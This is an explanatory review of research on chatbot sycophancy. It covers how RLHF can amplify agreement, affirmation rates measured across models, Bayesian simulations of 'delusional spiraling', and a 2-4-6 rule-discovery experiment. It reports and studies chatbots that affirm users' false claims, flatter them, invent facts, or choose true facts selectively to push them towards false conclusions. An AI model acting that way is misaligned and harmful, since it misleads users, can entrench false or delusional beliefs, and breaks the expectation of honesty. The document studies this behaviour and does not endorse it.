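# How chatbots that agree with users' false claims affect what those users believe

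## What does it mean for a chatbot to affirm a false claim, and how is the effect on belief measured?

People sometimes ask chatbots questions that assume something false. Suppose a father writes that coffee stunts growth and asks how to get his fifteen-year-old to give it up. An affirming reply would tell him he is right to worry and give him a three-week plan for cutting down. An evasive reply would say that caffeine and adolescence is a complicated subject, suggest talking to a doctor, and then give the same plan. A correcting reply would tell him that there is no good evidence that coffee affects height, and that lost sleep is a better reason to cut back.

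A chatbot affirms a claim when it responds as if the claim were true, even if it never writes "yes". If it gives the father only the three-week plan and doesn't mention height, it affirms his belief, because the plan builds on that belief. It corrects him if it tells him the claim is false and explains why. His belief is a misconception, meaning a false belief about something that can be checked.

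Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A single reply that affirms a false claim does not establish sycophancy, since the chatbot might have made the same mistake without knowing the user's opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore reserves the term "factual sycophancy" for cases where the user's apparent support for a claim leads a model to endorse it when it would otherwise reject it. Testers check this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. A user who sees only one reply cannot make this comparison, and the reply confirms the user's mistake whether or not it was sycophantic.

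### Why training favours agreement

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Its makers then train it further on human judgements, in a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices as a score, and the makers adjust the model towards high-scoring replies. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer those that agree with them, such replies score higher, and the training makes the model more likely to agree.

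In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with false claims. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply to a false claim scores higher than every correcting reply by the same margin *g*. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e* to the power *βg*, where *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. If *β* and *g* are both 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7. A model that agreed with a false claim 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time. The increase is therefore largest for models that were already divided between agreeing and correcting. Score gaps of this kind were common in their computational experiments.

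Training on approval may not fully explain why models defer to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told four recent models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim skewed the answers by about the same amount in both cases, and a claim attributed to an expert or a textbook skewed them more than the user's own opinion did. They conclude that models treat what a user asserts as evidence and give it too much weight. That is compatible with the RLHF account, since training on approval could have caused the excess weight. But it suggests that reducing deference has a drawback, because the instructions that made models defer less to users also made them less likely to accept reliable corrections.

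### Agreeing about facts, praising, and taking sides

The father's chatbot could also call him a thoughtful parent, or tell him he was right to confiscate his daughter's espresso machine. The word "sycophancy" covers these replies too, though they can't be checked against facts the way a claim about coffee and height can. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims, while 11 dealt with replies that build on a user's error without mentioning it. They also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

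Experiments on people often mix these behaviours. If researchers instruct a chatbot to agree, compliment and sympathise, and its users become more certain, the researchers can't tell which behaviour caused the change. A finding about one behaviour also may not hold for another. For example, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that chatbots affirm users' conduct 49% more often than people do, but we can't infer from this how often chatbots agree with a mistaken claim about caffeine.

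### What counts as an effect on belief

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that coffee stunts growth, and Omar thinks there is a 40% chance. Both then talk to a chatbot that agrees with whatever they tell it. Afterwards, Dana puts the chance at 85% and Omar puts it at 15%.

Dana still gives the wrong answer and Omar the right one, so accuracy, the share of correct answers, remains 50%. Their average belief in the claim is also still 50%. But each person's confidence in their own answer has risen from 60 to 85. Confidence is how likely a person thinks it is that their belief is true, and researchers usually ask for it on a scale from 0 to 100. A study that measured only accuracy or average belief in the claim would find no effect, even though Dana has become entrenched in a false belief and Omar has gained certainty from a conversation that would have made him just as certain of the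 opposite answer if he had started with it.

Some scoring rules do capture this. The Brier score squares the distance between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. For Dana and Omar together, it worsens from 0.26 to 0.37 because Dana's added confidence raises it more than Omar's gains lower it. Other researchers combine a person's answer and its strength in one scale. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people with a misconception about economics answered a two-stage question before and after a three-round chat, and anyone who switched to the economists' consensus scored 0 on a scale running up to 4.

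Disputed questions such as gun control have no correct answer to score against, so researchers measure attitude extremity, which is how far a person's position lies from the middle of the scale. Someone who moves from 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale of support has gone from an extremity of 20 to one of 30. Steve Rathje and colleagues, whose work Iyer (2025) summarises in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, asked people how much they supported gun control and how certain they were. A rise in either number means that opinion has hardened, but not necessarily that anyone is more mistaken.

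The remaining outcome is later correctability, or how readily a false belief weakens when someone corrects it. Two people with the same belief rating can differ in correctability. Few studies include the correction step needed to measure it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory and then gave them a correction, after which belief came back down.

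### How an experiment isolates the effect

People who seek out agreeable chatbots may already be unusually sure of themselves, so comparing them with everyone else would reveal little about the chatbots' effect. Researchers therefore assign participants to chatbots at random, which makes the groups similar at the start if there are enough participants. Each participant rates the belief before and after the conversation. Ratings change even when the chatbot has no effect, because people reconsider or simply answer differently the second time. To account for this, researchers often give one group a conversation of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as houseplants, and subtract that group's change from the change in the other groups.

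Suppose confidence rises from 60 to 70 in the group with the agreeable chatbot and from 60 to 63 in the houseplant group. The effect is 10 minus 3, or 7 points. To compare it with studies that used other scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread. If that is 20 points, the standardised effect size is 7/20, or 0.35. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average member of the agreeable group would be more confident than about 64% of the houseplant group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The choice of divisor matters because some researchers use the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings, which is often smaller. If that were 10 points, the same 7-point effect would become 0.7.

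The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Suppose people's belief in a false claim starts at 60, stays there after they talk to an agreeable chatbot, and falls to 50 after they talk to an argumentative one. The argumentative chatbot produced the entire 10-point gap. For this reason, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares its agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, and adds a challenging one in only some of its studies.

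For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a team from the University of Washington and five other institutions recruited 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese, and randomly assigned them to read one kind of reply: plain refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement from 1 to 5 before and after each reply, under the pretence that they were judging suggestions for study materials. Among English and German speakers, only plain refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, only 47% of English speakers' final ratings and 44% of German speakers' marked the statement as inaccurate, compared with about 29% in both languages after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback made a significant difference.

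This is limited evidence about entrenchment, because the statements came from academic exam questions, which few participants can have been attached to, and there was no houseplant group. But it does show that a reply can include a correction without correcting the user's belief. Replies to this kind of request averaged 47 lines, with pushback in two or three of them.

### How often chatbots affirm false claims

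Measured rates of affirmation are lowest in tests where the user states a plain falsehood and nothing else. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one such test, published in *Scientific Reports* by Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues. They wrote 100 false statements, including "Cheese is green" and the claim about coffee and growth, and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood in four of its 5,000 replies (0.08%), Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and ChatGPT 3.5 in 12.3%. The other four models each did so in less than 1.5%.

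ChatGPT 3.5, the weakest model, affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time it was asked and 18 the fiftieth time. In some conversations, the replies alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. All seven models are now old. The scoring also counted a reply as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but introduced another serious falsehood. In a companion test with increasingly hostile prompts, DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, but University of Arizona News attributes this mostly to sarcastic answers that the raters could not reliably interpret.

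Newer models do well on similar tests. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths they were given, even when the user posed as a convinced believer.

Chatbots may correct a false claim less often when it is part of a request for something else. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false premises, first on their own and then within a routine task. The models corrected between 80% and 99% of the premises presented alone, but between 19% and 90% of those corrections disappeared when the premises were part of a task. GPT-5.1 fell from correcting 96% of the premises to correcting 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 99% to 68%. The task prompts included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comment, which makes this a harsh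 test, though people do write such instructions. Chen and colleagues do not call the result sycophancy, because the pressure comes from the task and not from the user's opinion, but the reply still affirms the false claim to the person reading it.

*Pushback in a Haystack* tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, by asking them in five languages for search terms or papers about false statements. The models pushed back in 65% of replies, including the 29% of all replies that mixed pushback with affirmation. Whoever scores the replies has to decide whether a mixed reply counts as a success.

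Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, avoid the yes-or-no count altogether. They collected about 32 prompts on each of 349 claims, some credulous and some sceptical, and had other models judge how probable each prompt and each reply made the claim sound. Then they fitted a line for each claim:

log-odds of the reply = *α* + *β* × log-odds of the prompt

Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the score is *β*, averaged over the claims and multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the reply does not depend on what the user seems to think. Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in conversation ran from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. At +28, if GLM-5.2 would present a claim to a neutral user as 50% likely, it would present the same claim as about 65% likely to a user who sounds 90% sure of it. When the prompts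 assigned a task, Claude Fable 5 scored +19 and GLM-5.2 scored +70, which would raise the 65% in this example to 82%. All 18 models scored higher on tasks than in conversation.

Measured rates also depend on how difficult the questions are. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Both rates are far above 0.08%, but the questions were hard academic ones, the wrong suggestions were the options another model rated most plausible, and in half of the cases the user was right, so the model should have agreed. According to Iyer, the SycEval benchmark's older and often-quoted figure of 58% of interactions also includes cases where the user's objection was correct. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social flattery,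 ranks it as the least. The rates behind SycEval's ranking, however, range only from 57% to 62%.

The age of a claim may also affect whether a chatbot affirms it. Two tests from the last days of August 2026 seem to contradict each other. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online. A model may have few rebuttals to draw on when a claim is still spreading, which would fit the Arizona finding that models did worse on obscure statements. The myth about coffee and height is old, and plenty has been written against it, so the father would probably get a correction if he asked whether it was true. He is much less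 likely to get one when he asks for a three-week plan.

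## Why would agreement raise confidence even in a person who reasons well?

If the chatbot gives the father his three-week plan, he may become surer that coffee stunts growth without being foolish. The chatbot seems well informed about health, and it goes along with his belief. If a well-read friend did the same, he would have some reason to trust the belief more. In February 2026, two groups of researchers modeled this idea mathematically. Both found that an agreeable chatbot can make people confident of false things even if they make no mistakes in calculating how evidence should change their beliefs. The error comes mainly from what those people assume about how the chatbot chooses its replies.

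### What one piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about probability, tells a person how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that coffee stunts growth, so she starts with odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Suppose her chatbot mentions a study that found coffee drinkers to be shorter, and that she had a 60% chance of hearing about such a study if coffee stunts growth and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then also 1.5, so her odds rise to 2.25, a probability of about 69%. An equally strong study against the claim would have lowered her probability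 to 50%.

These percentages have to account for how the study reached Dana. If the chatbot would have found her a supporting study whether or not her claim was true, because she sounded like someone who wanted one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 60%. Dana can't tell from the chatbot's reply whether it is evidence for her claim, because the wording could be the same in both cases.

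### When the examples come from the user's own idea

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a person who is considering several explanations and tells a chatbot one of them. Her chance of naming each explanation equals the probability she assigns to it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore what she said and give her an example from the world as it is. The sycophantic chatbot gives her an example from the world as it would be if her explanation were true. She treats this example as if it came from the world as it is and updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule.

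This example assumes that coffee is harmless and that 100 people agree with Dana. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that coffee stunts growth, and forty tell it that coffee doesn't. With the percentages above, 36 of the sixty and 16 of the forty hear an example supporting the claim that coffee stunts growth, and the other 48 people hear an opposing one. The 52 who hear a supporting example become 69% confident in the claim, and those who hear an opposing one become 50% confident. Their average confidence is 60%, the same as before. An unbiased chatbot would have given supporting examples to only 40 of the 100, and the average would have fallen to about 58%.

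This works for any numbers. Write *p*(*h*) for a person's belief in a hypothesis *h*, and *s* for the hypothesis she states. Across all the hypotheses she might state, the chatbot produces an example *d* with probability

P(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* given *s*) × *p*(*s*)

Bayes' rule tells someone who hears *d* to change her belief in *h* to *p*(*d* given *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ P(*d*), with the same P(*d*) at the bottom. To average over examples, we multiply each new belief by the chance of its example, P(*d*), and add up. The two P(*d*)s cancel:

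average new belief in *h* = Σ *p*(*d* given *h*) × *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*)

The last step holds because the chances of all the possible examples add up to 1. The calculation doesn't include the truth about coffee, so the group learns nothing.

Each person's confidence does change, though. A user who sticks to her first idea keeps getting examples from a world in which it is true. For Dana, every ten examples would include about six that support her idea and four that don't, which multiplies her odds by 1.5², or 2.25. A little over fifty examples would raise her confidence from 60% to 99%. In the long run, about 60 of the 100 people would be nearly certain that coffee stunts growth and 40 nearly certain that it doesn't, with the average still at 60%.

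In the averaging argument, people choose again what to state after each example, while in the argument about growing certainty they stick to one hypothesis. The eventual split is the same either way, but someone who wavers early on may end up certain of a different idea from her first.

A user's confidence can rise this way without wishful thinking or a preference for agreeable evidence. The user's only mistake is to believe that the examples come from the world. Batista and Griffiths then tested the prediction on people who had to discover the rule behind a series of numbers.

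### When the chatbot picks whatever pleases the user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model meant to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. In the model, a user considers a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out giving each answer a 50% probability.

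In each round of conversation, the user states one of the answers, choosing each with the probability she currently assigns to it. The chatbot privately looks at two facts that bear on the question, each of which points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5. It then selects something to tell her, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot's choice in the third step depends on the sycophancy rate, π, the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever claim, true or false, will most increase the user's belief in the answer she just stated. Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who has doubts about the flu shot. One of the day's headlines is about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and another is about a child's severe allergic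 reaction. An impartial chatbot might mention either, but a sycophantic one would mention the allergic reaction or invent a study that did find a link.

The user in the basic version is naive, meaning she assumes every reply is impartial. Each item that agrees with her therefore multiplies her odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, five such items bring her to 7.6 to 1, or about 88% confidence, and it takes twelve to pass 99%. Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They chose that threshold to represent the point where someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

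The chatbot supports true answers as readily as false ones. But if chance has made a user 88% confident in one answer, she states it in almost nine rounds out of ten, and a chatbot with a high π supports it nearly every time.

An impartial chatbot hardly ever causes such a spiral, because evidence rarely favours a false answer strongly. In *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, Blume and Choi (2017) explain that the chance of the data ever favouring a false hypothesis over the true one by *k* to 1 is at most 1/*k*, even if a researcher running a clinical trial checks after every patient and never has to stop. Twelve more items for the false answer than against it favour it by about 130 to 1, so an impartial chatbot would bring a neutral user to that point in fewer than 0.8% of conversations. This limit no longer applies once the chatbot starts choosing what to show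 the user based on what she has said.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates (π). Spirals were significantly more common at π = 0.1 than with the impartial chatbot, and half the users spiralled at π = 1. At π = 1, the replies contain no information about the world, so users become convinced of the true answer about as often as the false one. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the simulation with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of users spiralled at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

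False information alone does some of this damage. A chatbot that invented all its facts at random, regardless of what the user said, would by chance push about 23% of naive users past the threshold in 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues simulated this kind of chatbot and found that the sycophantic one caused significantly more spirals at every rate above zero. The difference comes from the feedback loop between the user's statements and the chatbot's replies.

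They use the SycEval benchmark to suggest that real chatbots have a π of 50% to 70%. This is probably too high, because SycEval also counts cases where the user was right to object. According to Batista and Griffiths, models in that benchmark switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. That figure isn't quite π either, because the benchmark measures how models react to disagreement, while π covers every reply.

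### Limiting the chatbot to true facts

To test whether stopping chatbots from making things up would solve the problem, Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophant that could report only true facts but could choose which of its two facts to report. They liken it to a chatbot that looks things up and cites its sources but has been trained to win approval. This sycophant misled fewer users than one that could make things up, but the share of users misled still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

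Suppose that π is 1 and the user states the false answer. The chatbot has to disagree with her only when both of its facts point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). In the other 64% of rounds, it tells her a true fact that supports her mistake, although only 40% of all the facts support it.

The effect of this selection depends on what she already believes. If she thinks both answers are equally likely, she states each equally often, so the selection balances out and 40% of what she hears supports the false answer, just as with an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, most of what she hears supports it, and on average the true facts lead her further from the truth. Hearing three more facts for the false answer than against it is enough to make her that sure. With these numbers, about 15% of users would eventually become more than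 99% sure of the false answer if the conversation never ended. That is about twenty times the rate for an impartial chatbot, but far below the 50% for the inventing sycophant.

So the user could end up badly misinformed even if a fact-checker approved every sentence the chatbot wrote. She was misled by selective true evidence, meaning accurate facts chosen so that together they suggest a false conclusion. Researchers have also tested this kind of evidence on people.

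### Warning the user

Another remedy is to warn people that chatbots may be sycophantic. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates both her estimate of π and her belief about the question after each reply. On average she gets π about right, and if it is high, she stops giving the replies much weight and her belief stays near 50%.

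The warned user spiralled much less often than the naive user at every sycophancy rate, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg found that the warned user's rate stayed below 0.2% throughout and calls the warning a nearly complete defence. The two results are compatible because Konigsberg ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations at each setting. At that size, 0.2% is at most three conversations, too few to detect the small differences that appear in 10,000 conversations.

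The bound from clinical trials also applies to this user, because her picture of the chatbot is accurate. Averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, her confidence in the false answer can pass 99% in no more than about one conversation in a hundred. Sycophancy makes this error somewhat more common, but it remains rare. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can win more convictions even from a judge who knows the prosecutor's whole strategy. They also argue that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. That is a fair reason for concern, but nobody can estimate the number of victims by multiplying a billion by the simulation's rate, because the researchers say they chose its settings arbitrarily.

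With both remedies in place, a warned user and a chatbot limited to true facts, spirals were again rarer than among naive users. They still became more common as π rose, and exceeded the impartial baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. More surprisingly, the chatbot that stuck to the truth misled warned users more often than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths leave fainter statistical traces of sycophancy. The chances in their model make this concrete:

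| Chatbot | Agrees with a user who states the false answer | Agrees with a user who states the true answer | Agreement should multiply her odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Always picks the more agreeable true fact | 64% | 84% | 1.31 |
| Always agrees, inventing facts if necessary | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Users can soon recognize a chatbot that agrees with everything. But suppose the warned user is wrong and a chatbot selects facts that agree with her 64% of the time. If she were right, an impartial chatbot would agree with her 60% of the time. Even a careful user will struggle to tell these situations apart, and in the second she is right to grow more confident. The selected facts also carry some real information, so she shouldn't ignore them altogether. The same reasoning explains why the chatbot that invents facts is most dangerous to her at moderate values of π.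 At π = 1/3, it would also agree with her 60% of the time when she is wrong. Chandra and colleagues found that her risk declined beyond π = 0.6.

The user in the simulation could learn much more by stating the opposite opinion. The fact-selecting chatbot would then agree with her 84% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would agree only 40% of the time if her original opinion were right. But she switches sides only by chance, and does so less often as she becomes more sure of her opinion.

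People may also notice that a chatbot is sycophantic without giving its agreement less weight. Torres eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but carried on, as did Allan Brooks, whose conversations had convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery.

Konigsberg raises a different objection, that warnings don't protect the people the user talks to afterwards. In an extended simulation, the user leaves the chatbot and has a ten-round conversation with a listener who trusts her. When the chatbot's π was 0.8, a naive user's listener ended up 9.8 percentage points less confident in the truth than the listener of a user who had an impartial chatbot. For a warned user's listener, the gap was 9.4 points. Konigsberg describes this as contagion, but much of the gap is probably due to knowledge that the listener never received. A warned user who has stopped trusting her chatbot stays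 near 50% confidence and has little to pass on, while the user of an impartial chatbot has usually learned the truth.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The largest effects in both models occur only when the user thinks the chatbot is impartial. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, question whether people think this. In their model, users who correctly expect a certain amount of sycophancy work out how much weight each reply deserves, as with the 1.31 in the table. Greater sycophancy pushes users who lean in opposite directions further apart only if it exceeds what they are used to or if they are naive about it. In their experiment with 1,500 people, advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

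Still, an older experiment suggests that many people fail to make this correction even when it is easy. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers. Each participant saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then received more numbers from a computer that showed every number on the side of the guess and withheld most of the others. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Many still averaged only the numbers they saw, so their estimates leaned towards their first guess. Among participants who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. A reminder to think about the missing numbers reduced the neglect by about half.

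Chatbot users know much less about how a chatbot chooses its replies than Enke's participants, who knew for certain how the computer chose its numbers. But people sometimes take selection into account. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, participants drew different conclusions from the same kind of evidence depending on whether they believed it had been selected at random. A research summary in *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that people weigh an adviser's motives much as a Bayesian would, but are less alert to a speaker who exploits the way they will interpret him. Real users probably fall between the naive user and the warned one.

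The restriction to two answers matters less, since Batista and Griffiths allow any number of hypotheses and still find that confidence grows. Chandra and colleagues' user may be harder to mislead than a real person in one respect, because when she is 60% confident in one answer, she still argues for the other in four rounds out of ten. A real person who leans one way will usually keep stating the same view, which gives the chatbot a more consistent opinion to agree with. But a real person can also say that she doesn't know, and then the chatbot has no opinion to agree with.

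Both models also treat each item as independent evidence. Twelve separate studies might justify raising confidence from 50% to 99%, but one argument in twelve wordings would justify raising it only to 60%. A careful reasoner would notice the repetition, but Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count overlapping reports more than once. This error would make people behave more like the simulated user. Forgetting earlier evidence has the opposite effect. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people guessed which of two boxes a series of coloured beads came from, and gave too much weight to the latest beads. Someone like that would recover faster when a correction arrived.

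The user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation hears about the question only from the chatbot. In their model, adding an impartial source would have the same effect as lowering π. Suppose a naive user hears one impartial item for every reply from a chatbot with a π of 0.8. The sycophantic share of what she hears falls from 80% to 40%. The evidence then starts to pull her further into error when she is 65% confident in the false answer, rather than about 53%. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a later model in which the genuineness of a user's sources helps determine which of two stable opinions she settles into. Outside sources help less if she chooses them because they agree with her.

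### What a simulation can show about people

Researchers can change π in a simulation while holding everything else fixed, so Chandra and colleagues are right that sycophancy causes spirals in their simulated users. They also show that such a spiral could happen without stupidity or mental illness. Finding out whether it does happen to people, and how often, requires other kinds of evidence.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots merely echoed their users, as we would expect from the loop in the simulation.

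But the influence of any one chatbot message on the user halved in less than one of her turns. It could build up only if more such messages followed quickly, whereas in the Bayesian models each piece of evidence counts permanently. The chatbots' delusional messages also made their later messages more likely to be delusional, and this was the strongest influence on average. Neither Bayesian model includes this effect, because the chatbot in both responds only to what the user has just said. We can't infer causes from the logs, because a third factor could drive both sides of a conversation. We also can't infer how common such spirals are, because Mehta and colleagues looked for people who had experienced them.

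Popular accounts tend to skip these steps. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University article, presents the simulation under the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion". This can happen to the warned user, but only about as often as an unlucky run of honest evidence would mislead her. The user who is deluded half the time also reasons perfectly, but she starts from a false belief about her chatbot.

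Chandra and colleagues claim, more carefully, that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist. Konigsberg likewise expects the mechanism to appear in some form under less favourable conditions, but warns that human belief doesn't follow Bayes' rule and that the real likelihoods are unknown. Treating the ideal reasoner as an upper limit assumes that human failings always make things worse. Some do, such as counting the same argument twice, but stubbornness doesn't make people more vulnerable to this effect. A Bayesian who trusts her chatbot must update her belief each time it offers evidence, whereas a person who ignores what it tells her will still hold her original belief after 100 rounds.

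## What happens when people test a wrong idea with an agreeable chatbot?

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to work out what it was. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one followed the rule. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up" and proposed sets such as 8-10-12, which followed the rule. But the rule was just that the numbers increase, so 8-10-12 would have passed whether the guess was right or wrong. To discover their mistake, they needed to try a set that didn't fit their guess, such as 1-2-3, and see it pass.

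Psychologists use the term "positive test strategy" for testing a guess with examples that are expected to fit it. This is often a sensible way to look for information, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every test then comes back positive. An agreeable chatbot could cause the same problem by supplying only examples that fit the user's guess.

### A puzzle in which every clue is true

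Batista and Griffiths used Wason's puzzle to test their mathematical prediction that such examples make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. They changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot supply the new sets. If someone guessed "goes up by 2", the chatbot could show them only sets that went up by 2, all of them true examples of the rule. The experiment therefore tested the effect of selective true evidence on people instead of simulated users.

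The 557 participants all started with 2-4-6. They typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then gave them a new set, and they guessed and rated again. After one more set, they gave their final guess and rating. Half of them finished the study in under five and a half minutes. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the chatbot:

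| Version | How it chose the next set | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the guess (after "goes up by 2", perhaps 2-8-14) | 14.1% |
| Flattering | No instruction about sets, but an instruction to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the guess (after "goes up by 2", perhaps 8-10-12) | 8.4% |
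| Default assistant | No instruction about which sets to choose | 5.9% |

Confidence showed the opposite pattern. It rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with the default assistant, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming version and 56.8 with random sets. Among the people who never found the rule, those with the confirming version became 10.5 points more confident, and those with the disconfirming version became 15.8 points less confident. Because participants could change their guess between rounds, some of the first group may have become surer of a different wrong idea from the one they started with.

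The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on finding the rule. Confidence differed by about one standard deviation between the confirming and disconfirming versions, which is a large effect. Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming version, but the gap of 5.7 percentage points was small enough that it could be due to chance. Sets that contradicted people's guesses made them less confident without clearly helping them find the rule.

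Random sets may have worked better because they ruled out more guesses at once. Someone who sees 2-8-14 has to give up "goes up by 2" but can switch to "goes up in equal steps". A set like 18-4-10 would rule out both, along with any other idea about order. The random version is also the closest to the unbiased chatbot in the mathematical model. Batista and Griffiths hadn't listed the comparison between random sets and the default assistant among their predictions, but the difference is too large to explain by chance.

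Even so, about seven in ten people who saw two random sets missed the rule. The sets mostly made people less sure of wrong guesses. That was appropriate, but the average fall in confidence was so steep that people who found the rule probably lost confidence too. If they had all stayed as confident as before, the rest would have had to lose about 80 points each.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where about 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. This can't explain the difference in confidence, because confidence in the random group would still have fallen by about 48 points on average if all the missing people had kept their original rating. The dropouts could have inflated the discovery rate if the most confused people left. But if 16% of the group also gave no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would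 still have been about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant, the version most relevant to everyday use, behaved indistinguishably from the one they had told to confirm people's guesses. They base this on a test in which two average changes in confidence count as equivalent if they differ by less than about 11 points. People's confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default assistant, a small but statistically significant change that, by the same standard, is also equivalent to no change. A safer reading is that the default assistant left people roughly as sure as they had been, and nearly always wrong, when different examples would have made them less sure.

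We also can't tell whether those people would have done better alone, because no group chose its own sets as Wason's participants did. The default assistant may have confirmed guesses for reasons other than a trained preference for agreement. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for an example that fits it. Finally, people don't have long-standing opinions about 2-4-6, and nothing depends on the answer. Batista and Griffiths think the effect on deeply held beliefs could be weaker or stronger.

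### Does flattery matter less than the choice of examples?

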